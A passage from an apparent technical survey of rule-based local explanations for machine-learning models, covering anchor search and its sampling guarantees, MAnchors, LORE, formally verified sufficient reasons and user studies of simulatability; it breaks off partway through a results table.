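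The program keeps "x1 = 1". Its upper bound is 0.803, so it is clearly not an anchor, and a second round begins. The program draws 20 samples for each of two longer rules. "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" matches all 20 times, for a lower bound of 0.78, and "x1 = 1 and x3 = 0" matches 10 times, for an upper bound of 0.81. These two bounds are close enough to end the round after 40 queries. But a lower bound of 0.78 doesn't establish a precision of 0.95, so the program draws another 78 samples for the winner. They all match, which raises the lower bound above 0.95 after 98 samples in total.

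The search used 1,538 queries on a model with eight possible inputs. Querying each input once would have given every precision exactly. More than nine tenths of the 1,538 queries were used to choose between two equally good first steps. A beam of ten would have avoided that comparison by keeping all three candidates. Sampling is more useful when there are many possible inputs, because the number of samples needed to compare two rules depends on their precisions, not on the number of inputs. Comparing these two would take just as many samples if the model had a trillion possible inputs.

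### What the guarantee covers

Ribeiro and colleagues set B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. When the program keeps a single rule, each round guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen candidate's precision is no more than ε below the best candidate's. When it keeps a beam of B rules, the guarantee is that the least precise rule kept is no more than ε below the least precise of the true best B. The program returns a rule as the anchor only if a separate test, which does not use ε, shows that the rule's precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

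The program may still miss the anchor with the greatest possible coverage, because it may have dropped the only rule that led there. For example, if the model that returns 1 when x1 and x2 are equal has 100 irrelevant features instead of one, all 102 candidates in the first round have a precision of 0.5. A beam of ten is then in effect chosen at random, and it leaves out both x1 and x2 about 81 per cent of the time. When that happens, the program will probably return a much longer rule than necessary, even though the rule passes the precision test and the guarantee for each round holds.

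The risk δ also applies to each round separately. The nine-condition anchor for the married man takes nine rounds, and with a 5 per cent risk in each, we can only be sure that the probability of all nine guarantees holding is at least 0.55. The true probability is likely to be higher, since the bounds are cautious.

An anchor's guarantee covers only samples from the perturbation distribution of the input it was computed for. Two anchors computed for different inputs can therefore both apply to a third input and predict different labels for it. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely when precision is high. If it happens, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

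They report that every explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate. In rare cases, KL-LUCB needs a very large number of samples to separate two candidates. For these cases, they suggest raising ε or δ or capping the number of samples, although a search that hits the cap loses its guarantee for that round. They leave the sensitivity of the results to these settings for future work.

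### No weights, no gradients

The search needs only labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run it on LSTMs, an image classifier, a translation system and ensembles of 400 decision trees. The ensembles are a useful test because gradient-based explanation methods don't work on them. An ensemble's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The model doesn't have to come from machine learning. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) present another method that works only by querying, and they count old business software and hand-written expert systems among the possible black boxes. They assume that the user can query the system as often as necessary, which they say is realistic in court cases or when a company stress-tests a component. It is less realistic for an outsider who pays for each call to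 a commercial model.

Each query takes longer on a model with more parameters, but the number of queries does not directly depend on the model's size. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) timed the standard search on several models using a server with four graphics processors. Explaining one prediction took 0.23 seconds on average for a small neural network trained on census data. It took 513 seconds to explain one review's sentiment label from Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, explaining their 2,100 test reviews one after another would take more than 12 days.

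### Reusing old rules

MAnchors speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier searches. Whenever the program explains an input from scratch, it stores an intermediate rule that has passed a precision of 0.8 but may not yet have reached 0.95. Such rules are short and general, so they are more likely to be reusable. For a new input, the program retrieves the rule of the most similar stored input, if the two are similar enough. It replaces each predicate in that rule with the closest feature of the new input, then starts the ordinary search from the resulting rule instead of the empty rule.

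Yu and colleagues illustrate the replacement step with two positive sentences. The anchor for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" is "best", while the anchor for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot" is "nice". A program that looked only for exact repeats would find nothing to reuse.

| Model and task | Standard search | MAnchors | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, census income | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 46% |
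| Neural network, census income | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 51% |
| Random forest, census income | 8.5 s | 4.0 s | 54% |
| Random forest, review sentiment | 32 s | 19 s | 32% |
| YOLOv8, photographs | 61 s | 32 s | 47% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), news topics | 259 s | 89 s | 66% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), review sentiment | 270 s | 59 s | 78% |
| Llama 3 (8B), review sentiment | 513 s | 59 s | 87% |

The gain is greatest where the standard search is slowest. With small models, sampling takes less of the total time, so avoiding it saves less. The memory also starts empty, and in tests it took up to 100 inputs per category to fill.

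The faster search returns slightly worse rules. When the retrieved input isn't a good match, the rule starts with conditions that don't help much, and the program has to add more to reach the threshold. For Llama, the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. These changes are about as large as Yu and colleagues allowed, since they chose the settings that gave the greatest speed-up while keeping the average change below 10 per cent for coverage and 25 per cent for length. For Gemma on review sentiment, coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13, which they describe as modest.

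They also ran both searches with δ = 0.6, which they call the default for anchors, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. With δ = 0.6, the program can accept a rule with only 40 per cent confidence that its precision is at least 0.95. The comparison between the two searches still seems fair, since both used the same value. But a user who wanted the 95 per cent confidence of the 2018 paper would need more samples, and so more time, than the table shows.

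### What the program for text looks for

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) analyses the official code for text mathematically and finds two differences between its default settings and the method in the 2018 paper. The code replaces each free word, with probability 1/2, by a placeholder for an unknown word instead of swapping free words for similar ones. It also looks for the shortest rule that meets the precision threshold, rather than the one with the greatest coverage.

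They explain the second change by saying that coverage can take a lot of computation and that short rules tend to have more of it. With the placeholder, the change makes no difference to coverage as the 2018 paper defines it. Each word survives with probability 1/2, so a rule with k words has a coverage of (1/2)^k, and the shortest rule has the most. But Lopardo and colleagues define coverage as the share of real documents that contain the rule's words, so a rule with one rare word can cover fewer reviews than a rule with two common ones. In one of their examples, the four-word rule "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" has a precision of 0.97 and still covers 12 per cent of restaurant reviews.

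To prove anything about the output, they replace the beam search with an exhaustive one that considers every rule, keeps the shortest valid ones and picks the most precise of those. This search is infeasible in practice. By their formula, a 20-word review would need about 56,000 samples for each of a million rules to be 95 per cent sure that every precision estimate is as accurate as their argument requires. They report that, on examples small enough to check, an exhaustive search that estimates precision from samples gives very similar results to the official code.

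One of their theorems is about a model that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is correctly "very" and "good". If a review contains "very" five times and "good" once, the program tests the rule "good" by replacing each "very" with probability 1/2, so all five disappear in only 1 of 32 samples. The rule then has a precision of 31/32, or 0.97, and "very" drops out of the explanation although the model still requires it. With four occurrences, the precision would be 15/16, or 0.94, and "very" would stay. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official code 100 times on each case and saw the same switch, with some random variation.

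The exhaustive search provably never includes a word that the model ignores, as long as it uses exact precisions. This guarantee does not hold when a program estimates precision from samples, nor does it hold for the official code. An anchor computed in practice may therefore include a word that has no effect on the model.

Their main results are about linear classifiers, which give each word a score and label a document positive if the total is above zero. The score of word j is s_j = λ_j·v_j, where λ_j is the model's coefficient and v_j is larger for words that appear in fewer documents. Suppose word j occurs m_j times in the document and the rule fixes a_j of those occurrences. Across the altered documents, the total score then has a mean M and a variance V:

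M = λ₀ + ½ Σ s_j(m_j + a_j)

V = ¼ Σ s_j²(m_j − a_j)

λ₀ is the model's constant term. The total is a sum of many independent coin flips, so it roughly follows a normal distribution, and the rule's precision is approximately Φ(M/√V), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Fixing a word with a positive score raises the mean and lowers the variance, both of which help when the mean is positive. Using this approximation, they prove that the exhaustive search picks only words with positive scores and takes the highest first, provided that λ₀ is not too negative.

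An explanation of a linear model should behave this way, but the proof is weaker than it looks for documents of ordinary length. Its bound on the approximation's error is never smaller than 7.15/√d, where d is the number of distinct words. For a review with 100 distinct words that is 0.7, which rules out very little. Lopardo and colleagues report that the approximation was very good in practice, even for short documents.

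They then compared the official code with the theory on three sets of reviews. They measured the overlap between each anchor and the same number of top-scoring words, as the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews. For reviews where the model's confidence was below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. Their explanation is that many rules of the same length pass when the model is confident, and the code picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, add that the official code isn't designed to return the best anchor. The three words in an anchor for a confident prediction may therefore not be the three most important ones.

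They have no proof for neural networks, but they tried a similar comparison, replacing the coefficient λ_j with the gradient of the network's output with respect to word j. On networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 and was usually higher for less confident predictions. They suggest that someone with access to the gradients could get much the same words faster, without running the search. The explanation would then no longer come from queries alone.

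### Reading a rule off a decision tree

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), a method by Guidotti and colleagues, first creates 1,000 altered inputs with a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the explained input and recombines and mutates them over ten generations. Half of the population evolves towards inputs that are close to the original and get the same label, and the other half towards close inputs that get a different label. This concentrates the samples around the decision boundary. LORE then trains a small decision tree on the samples and their labels. The rule consists of the conditions along the path that the explained input follows through the tree.

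In LORE's example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through LORE's decision tree gives the rule "age at most 25, job = clerk, income at most 900". Other paths in the same tree lead to approval, and LORE returns those that require the fewest changes. Either an income above 900 or a different type of job would be enough. An anchor search gives no such counterfactual rules. It also needs somebody to divide numbers such as age into bands beforehand, while a tree chooses its own cut-off points. However, LORE as published works only on tables.

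Guidotti and colleagues compared their method, LORE, with anchors on three datasets. LORE's rules had greater coverage and about the same precision. Their features also varied less when the researchers explained the same input ten times. For a support vector machine trained on German credit data, the average overlap in features between runs was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for anchors. The researchers were testing their own method, but their results fit the finding of Lopardo and colleagues that the anchors code often chooses at random among equally valid rules.

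LORE's weakness is that its rules describe the tree, whose predictions can differ from the model's. For a random forest trained on census data, the tree's label for the explained input matched the model's only 90 per cent of the time. In the other cases, LORE explained an output the model hadn't produced. An anchor can't fail in this way, because the search counts matches with the model's actual output. LORE's counterfactuals are even less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues changed inputs as the counterfactual rules prescribed, the model's label agreed with the tree's prediction in about 59 per cent of cases, so a refused applicant who followed such a rule could easily be refused again.

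### When the output is a paragraph

Precision measures how often f(z) = f(x), which is easy to check when the outputs are labels. But a language model that answers in free text may never produce the same paragraph twice. The MAnchors tests avoid this problem by using Llama and Gemma as classifiers that pick a sentiment or a news topic, so two outputs are the same if their labels match.

For longer outputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explain a single fact about the output and leave the explanation of complete outputs to future work. One of their examples is a system that translates English into Portuguese, where the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun. The system uses "Esta" when it translates "This is the question we must address", and the anchor for the presence of that word is "This", "is" and "question". When the sentence is about a "problem", which is masculine in Portuguese,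 the translation has "Este" and the anchor contains "problem" instead of "question". The same method could be used to find which words in a request are sufficient for a chatbot to refuse it.

Researchers have developed tests for whether two complete answers mean the same thing. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge entailment in each direction. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a small language model, Qwen3 4B, as a judge because counting shared words is too crude. "The early Polish state" and "Poland" share no words but can be the same answer to a question. Neither paper computes rules, but either test could replace the equals sign in the definition of precision.

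With this replacement, a precision figure would depend on the judge as well as the model. If a judge accepted 98 per cent of true matches and no false ones, a rule with a true precision of 0.96 would score 0.94 and fail the usual threshold, so the search would add unnecessary conditions. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, the small judge differed from a larger one mostly by being stricter, especially about less obvious rewordings, which would lower the measured precision in the same way. The entailment test also adds two queries to every sample and shows the judge the question that both answers respond to. In an anchor search, the question changes from sample to sample, so somebody would have to decide which version to show the judge.

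Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so they can give answers with different meanings to the same request. Even a rule that fixes every word of the request might then fail, and the search could end without finding an anchor. Turning off the randomness solves this, but the anchor then describes the model in a setting its users may never encounter.

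## Rules proved to hold without exception

The anchor search tests a rule on a sample of altered inputs, so it can't rule out exceptions. Someone with the model's weights can sometimes prove that a rule has none.

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the output, whatever values the remaining features R take:

f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every input z

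The input (x_S; z_R) takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. The three-input model returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3 is 1, so {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason for its output on (1, 1, 0).

Fixing every feature guarantees the prediction, so researchers look for minimal reasons. "Minimal" has two senses. A reason is subset-minimal if dropping any of its features would break the guarantee, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. For the input (1, 1, 1), {x1, x2} is subset-minimal because neither feature is sufficient alone, but it isn't cardinally minimal because {x3} is also a sufficient reason.

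An anchor relaxes this definition. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a probabilistic sufficient reason as a set S for which

P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

The left-hand side is the precision of the rule that fixes S, so δ plays the same role as the threshold τ for anchors. Setting δ to 1 recovers the strict definition, as long as the distribution gives every input nonzero probability. The anchor search relaxes the guarantee further by estimating the probability from samples. It also looks for the greatest coverage, whereas most work on sufficient reasons looks for the fewest features.

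### Prime implicants and abductive explanations

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, asked which features, once fixed, keep the decision the same whatever values the other features take. They called these sets of fixed features prime-implicant explanations. In logic, a prime implicant is a combination of conditions that guarantees a formula is true, but would no longer do so if any condition were removed.

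One of their examples is a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. It admits six of the 16 possible kinds of applicant, including everyone with work experience and good grades, so those two facts are a sufficient reason for admitting an applicant for whom all four are true. There are also two longer subset-minimal reasons for admitting the same applicant. One is a first application, passing the exam and good grades, and the other is work experience, a first application and passing the exam.

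Shih and colleagues find such reasons without listing every applicant by converting the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and merges branches that lead to the same decisions. The diagram always agrees with the classifier, but it can be very large. For the simplest classifiers they consider, with n yes-or-no features, their bound on its size grows like 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 features.

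Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translate the model into a logical formula instead of building the whole diagram. They then use a solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true, to look for an input that has the fixed features but gets a different label. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the features are sufficient. They call the results abductive explanations, because abduction means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would account for it. The solver needs the model's internals, but it still proves a statement about inputs and outputs.

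The running example is a model of seven tiny decision trees that classifies animals. Each tree checks one feature and gives a score to one class, and the class with the highest score wins. A bear gives milk, so "mammal" scores 0.3615. The program starts with all seven of the bear's features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Freeing "no feathers" could raise the score for "bird" to 0.2853, which isn't enough to win, so that feature stays free. If the program also frees "gives milk", an animal with feathers and no milk is classified as a bird, so the program fixes "gives milk" again. None of the other five features can raise a score above 0.2, so the program frees them all. The explanation is the single condition "gives milk".

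### What a thousand samples can miss

If a rule fails for one in 10,000 of the altered inputs that satisfy it, the probability that 1,000 samples all miss the exceptions is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. With the 98 matching samples that were enough to pass the 0.95 threshold in the earlier search, it is 99 per cent. The program would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one exception.

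This rule would still be an excellent anchor, with a precision of 0.9999. But a bank that applied it to a million similar cases would encounter about 100 exceptions, and someone trying to exploit the model might look for them.

Exceptions to an anchor can also be ordinary. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the anchors code on their animal model to explain why it labels a pit viper a reptile. The anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" (the viper's record lists it as toothless). A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian.

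The solver's rule for the viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It doesn't mention venom, the only feature that the tree for reptiles tests. Each condition keeps down the score of one rival class, and together they ensure that "reptile" has the highest score even for a snake without venom.

### Checking anchors against every possible input

Ignatiev and colleagues then tested anchors on larger models, which had 50 trees per class, each up to three questions deep. They used five datasets about people, with 15,467 distinct records in all. For every record they computed an anchor and used the solver to search for an exception. If there was none, they checked whether any of the anchor's conditions could be removed without allowing one. If there was an exception, they repaired the rule by running the procedure from the bear example, but tried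 to free the anchor's features last.

| Data | Anchors with an exception | Anchors with a redundant condition | Anchors correct and minimal | Average conditions, anchor | Average conditions, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
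| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors did well on the loans data, where a rule without exceptions needs only 1.4 conditions on average, so an anchor has few conditions to leave out. On the German credit data, such a rule needs nine conditions, while the average anchor has about two. The corrected rules are safer, but a rule with nine conditions is harder to read and applies to fewer people.

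LIME had fewer exceptions than anchors on four of the five datasets, which surprised the researchers. However, they set the number of features in LIME's explanations to match that of a proven explanation. Anchors had no preset length and were usually shorter.

A single exception was enough to count an anchor as incorrect, so the high percentages don't show how often each anchor is wrong. An anchor with a precision of 0.9999 would fail this test just as one with a precision of 0.6 would.

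*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) measured how common the exceptions were. The test used small neural networks, with about 25 units per layer, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, which makes them easy to translate into logic. A program called a model counter estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula without listing them. These counts give a rule's precision over all possible inputs, which is the number of inputs that satisfy the rule and get the same label, divided by the number that satisfy the rule.

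Narodytska and colleagues computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The anchors code reported an average precision above 0.99. The counted precision differed from the reported figure by an average of 0.13 for the loans data, 0.25 for the North Carolina data and 0.34 for the census data. They conclude that the code's estimates can be unrealistically high.

Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The count gives every combination of features the same weight, whereas the anchors program draws its replacement entries from real records. In the three-input model, changing only the distribution raised the precision of "x1 = 1" from 0.75 to 0.96. The test therefore probably measures the effect of the choice of distribution more than the quality of the search.

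Narodytska and colleagues also counted only the inputs that satisfied the anchor and differed from the explained input in at most half of the other features. The average gap fell to 0.08 for the loans data and 0.20 for the census data, but only to 0.21 for the North Carolina data.

### Counterexamples that never occur

A defender of anchors can reply that many of these counterexamples describe people who don't exist. A solver allowed to combine features freely can refute an income rule with a teenage widow who has a doctorate. The toad is a real counterexample, but the percentages in the table don't distinguish real counterexamples from impossible ones.

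One response is to describe the possible inputs and ignore the rest. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues let the user write constraints in logic, and their program samples only altered inputs that satisfy them. In a bank's client data, one constraint is that students are unmarried and under 35. Another is that a client has no result from an earlier sales campaign exactly when the bank has never contacted them before.

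Their tool, CLIME, produces weights like LIME's instead of rules. They used it to explain a prediction about whether one client would open a deposit account. Without constraints, three of the five most important features were about earlier contact with the client. When the researchers added constraints that tie those three features closely together, only one of the three stayed in the top five.

An exact test can use the same constraints. The formula that Narodytska and colleagues give to the model counter already has a place for a description of valid inputs. A proof then covers only those inputs, so the rules can be shorter. If no student is married, for example, a rule that fixes "student" doesn't also need to fix "unmarried".

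Constraints do not settle the whole dispute, because they rule out impossible inputs but don't distinguish common inputs from rare ones. Somebody also has to write them, which is feasible for a bank's records. Narodytska and colleagues note that it may not be possible for images, and it is hard to imagine a formula that picks out every realistic photograph of a dog.

### Remove and verify

For ordinary neural networks, a verifier does the solver's job. Given a range for each input, it tries to prove that the network's label stays the same throughout. The standard way to find a subset-minimal reason with a verifier is the procedure from the bear example:

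1. Fix every feature at its value in the explained input.
2. Free one feature, and ask the verifier whether any allowed values of the free features could change the label.
3. If the verifier proves that none could, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Move on to the next feature, and stop after trying each feature once.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate the verifier's role with a network that has three inputs. For the input (0, 1, 1), it gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. Suppose the first input can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two stay fixed. One hidden unit computes two times the first input, plus two times the second, plus the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Propagating such ranges through the network shows that class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class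 2 scores higher whatever the first input is, so that input doesn't need to be fixed. The second input can vary as well, which leaves the third as a sufficient reason by itself.

One pass through the features is enough, because if freeing a feature could change the label early on, it could still do so later, when more features are free.

But the length of the reason can depend on the order in which the program tries to free the facts. For the university applicant with all four facts, if the program starts with work experience, it can free it, because the other three facts still guarantee admission. None of those three can then be freed, so the reason has three conditions. If the program instead starts with the fact that this is a first application and then tries the exam, it can free both, leaving only work experience and good grades. Both reasons are subset-minimal, and the program cannot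 determine in advance which order will give the shorter one.

In practice, the order in which pixels are tested has a large effect on the size of the reason. For a network that recognises handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, Bassan and colleagues found reasons averaging 153 pixels when they first tried to free the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, compared with 231 when they followed the pixels' original order.

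These proofs also cover only small changes. In the digit experiments, each free pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a brightness scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. The label might still change if a free pixel went from black to white. Widening the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average reason from 59 pixels to 219, so a proven explanation still depends heavily on which altered inputs someone chooses to allow.

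### How hard the search is

Verifying a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Remove-and-verify has to verify the network once per feature. Finding a cardinally minimal reason is harder still and can require a number of verifications that grows exponentially with the number of features.

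In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues summarise what earlier researchers proved about simpler models. For a single decision tree, a subset-minimal reason can be found quickly, but finding a cardinally minimal one is NP-hard. More surprisingly, the probabilistic version is harder than the strict one, since even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard to find for a decision tree.

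The probabilistic version is harder because freeing a feature can raise precision as well as lower it. One example is a model that returns 1 when x1 and x2 are equal, with the input (1, 1) and a distribution in which each feature is independently 0 in 98 per cent of samples. Fixing both features gives a precision of 1, and freeing either one lowers it to 0.02. Freeing both gives a precision of 0.96, because both features are then nearly always 0. The empty rule therefore passes a threshold of 0.95, but a program that frees one feature at a time never reaches it, because it would first have to accept a rule with a precision of 0.02.

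The new results from 2026 are about global reasons, which concern a model's outputs in general. To define one, Bassan and colleagues average the probability in the definition of a local reason over all explained inputs x. They prove that fixing another feature can never lower this average. In the three-input model, with each feature 1 half the time, fixing x3 lowers the precision for (1, 1, 0) from 0.625 to 0.25 but raises the average over all inputs from 0.53 to 0.81.

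Removing features one at a time therefore always produces a subset-minimal global reason. If the distribution is a fixed list of real inputs, this is fast for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. Finding a subset-minimal local reason on the same list remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. If the features are independent, a simple method finds a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of a cardinally minimal one. For local reasons, no fast method can guarantee any such factor, even when the list contains only one input, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

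A global reason doesn't help a refused loan applicant much, because it identifies the features that usually determine the bank's decisions, but the applicant wants to know about their own.

### Proofs for larger networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the search for local reasons with abstraction-refinement. The program merges units that behave alike to form a much smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. If these ranges prove that a set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network, the set is also sufficient for the original. If they don't, the program looks for a counterexample and checks it on the original network. If the counterexample is only a side effect of the merging, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The smaller network starts with 10 per cent of the units and gains another 10 per cent each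 time.

Bassan and colleagues tested this on 100 images for each of three networks. The table gives the average time per image and the number of weights, calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Images | Weights in the network | Remove and verify | With abstraction-refinement | Anchors proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
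| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% |

Finding an anchor took about a second or less per image, but most anchors failed the test, even though it allowed only tiny changes to the pixels they left free. The proofs are reliable but slow, and the version of Llama 3 that Yu and colleagues explained with anchors is nearly 2,000 times the size of the largest of these networks.

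Another approach is to train a network that is easier to reason about. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network, adds up their outputs, and predicts "yes" if the total is at least zero. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this structure makes even cardinally minimal reasons practical to find.

Suppose the total for an input is 3, and changing each of three features could lower it by at most 1, 1.5 and 2.5. If we free the feature worth 2.5 first, only 0.5 is left, so the other two have to stay fixed. If we start with the least harmful features instead, we can free the ones worth 1 and 1.5, and only one has to stay fixed. For an additive model, this order always gives the smallest reason. The program therefore uses a verifier to rank the features by the harm they could do, one small network at a time. It then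 finds the cut-off by repeatedly halving the ranked list, so it has to verify the whole model only a few times.

On datasets about breast cancer, credit and home-equity loans, the reasons had on average 4.0, 3.8 and 5.6 features and took 36, 133 and 318 seconds to find. Ordinary remove-and-verify, starting with the features to which the output was least sensitive, gave reasons with 16.3, 3.8 and 9.5 features. The new method was much faster on the first two datasets but slower on the home-equity data, where remove-and-verify took 250 seconds.

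The researchers also tried replacing every proof with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25 per cent for the home-equity data. Although each small network takes only one number as input, 1,000 samples could miss a narrow peak or dip in its output.

Additive models gain this convenience by ignoring combinations of features, so they cannot represent "x1 and x2 are equal", for example. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the difficulty returns in full once each small network can take a few features as input, even with a fixed limit on how many.

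Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. One works when few of the small networks share features. The other requires the rule to hold even when a free feature takes different values in different parts of the model at once, which lets the program examine each part separately. However, this stricter test can reject a rule that has no exceptions. In their example, the total stays at 1 whether the free feature x2 is 0 or 1, but the test rejects the rule because the total falls to −4 when one part of the model uses x2 = 0 and another uses x2 = 1. They report that, across nine datasets, their methods found much smaller reasons than remove-and-verify, often in less time, and for models that were more accurate than purely additive ones.

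## Whether anchors help people predict a model

Even a rule without exceptions is of little use if readers can't apply it to new cases. Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input.

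Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to help people predict a model's output. They argue that people can hardly claim to understand a model if their confident predictions about it are often wrong. Their main measure is therefore human precision, the share of a person's confident predictions that match the model's output. Anchors should keep human precision high, because a person can check whether a rule applies to a new case, and when it does, it nearly always predicts the output correctly.

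### Simulated users

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues tested simulated users, which were programs that imitated people. The researchers trained three models on each of three datasets, which covered census incomes, reoffending in North Carolina and Lending Club loans. They computed an anchor and a LIME explanation for every case in one part of the data, and the simulated users applied each explanation to cases in another part.

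A simulated user with an anchor predicts only when the rule applies. It is less obvious what a user would do with LIME, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. A naive user applies the LIME weights to every new case, however different it is from the explained one. A selective user predicts only if the weights give a probability above some threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold until the selective user was as precise as the user with anchors, so they could compare how many cases each explanation covered.

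| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, selective LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Census, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Census, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
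| Reoffending, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The precision columns make anchors look better than they are, because the naive user has to answer every question while the user with an anchor answers only the ones it covers. For the neural network trained on the reoffending data, an anchor covered about one case in 90.

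The coverage columns are a fairer comparison, and the selective LIME user did better in five of their nine rows. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody could be this selective in practice, because they had to look at the test data to set the thresholds. These ranged from 67 to 91 per cent and often differed a lot between models trained on the same data. LIME's weights seem to contain about as much predictive information as an anchor does, but a user has no way of knowing when to rely on them.

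### Choosing which anchors to show

A single anchor covers so few cases that understanding the whole model takes several. Many anchors overlap, so instead of picking them at random, Ribeiro and colleagues use submodular pick, a procedure they had introduced with LIME. It first selects the anchor that covers the most cases in the validation data, then the one that covers the most remaining cases, and so on until it has as many as the user is willing to read.

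"Submodular" here means that an anchor never adds more new cases to a list than it would have added to a shorter version of that list. Therefore, repeatedly choosing the anchor that adds the most new cases always covers at least 63 per cent as many cases as the best possible set of the same size.

For the boosted trees trained on the reoffending data, an average anchor covers 4.8 per cent of cases, so ten average anchors would cover only 48 per cent even if none overlapped. Ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50 per cent. Anchors covered more cases than LIME at the same precision when the researchers used submodular pick for both, but neither method was clearly ahead when they chose the explanations at random.

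### Twenty-six students

The participants in the 2018 paper were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at a second. Before the first explanation and after each one, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They saw anchors for one of two datasets (census incomes and reoffending) and LIME explanations for the other. They were to predict only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

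The last column of the table is precision multiplied by the share of questions answered, which roughly estimates the share of all cases the students got right.

| Data and explanations seen | Precision | Questions answered | Seconds per prediction | Correct, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 44% |
| Census, one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 61% |
| Census, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 43% |
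| Census, two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 71% |
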